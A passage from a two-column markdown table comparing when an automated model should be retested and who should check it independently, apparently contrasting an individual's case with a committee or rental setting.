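| Retesting | When her circumstances or the model change | When the membership, the rent or the model changes |
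| Independent checking | By someone other than the vendor | By someone other than the vendor or the committee that hired it |
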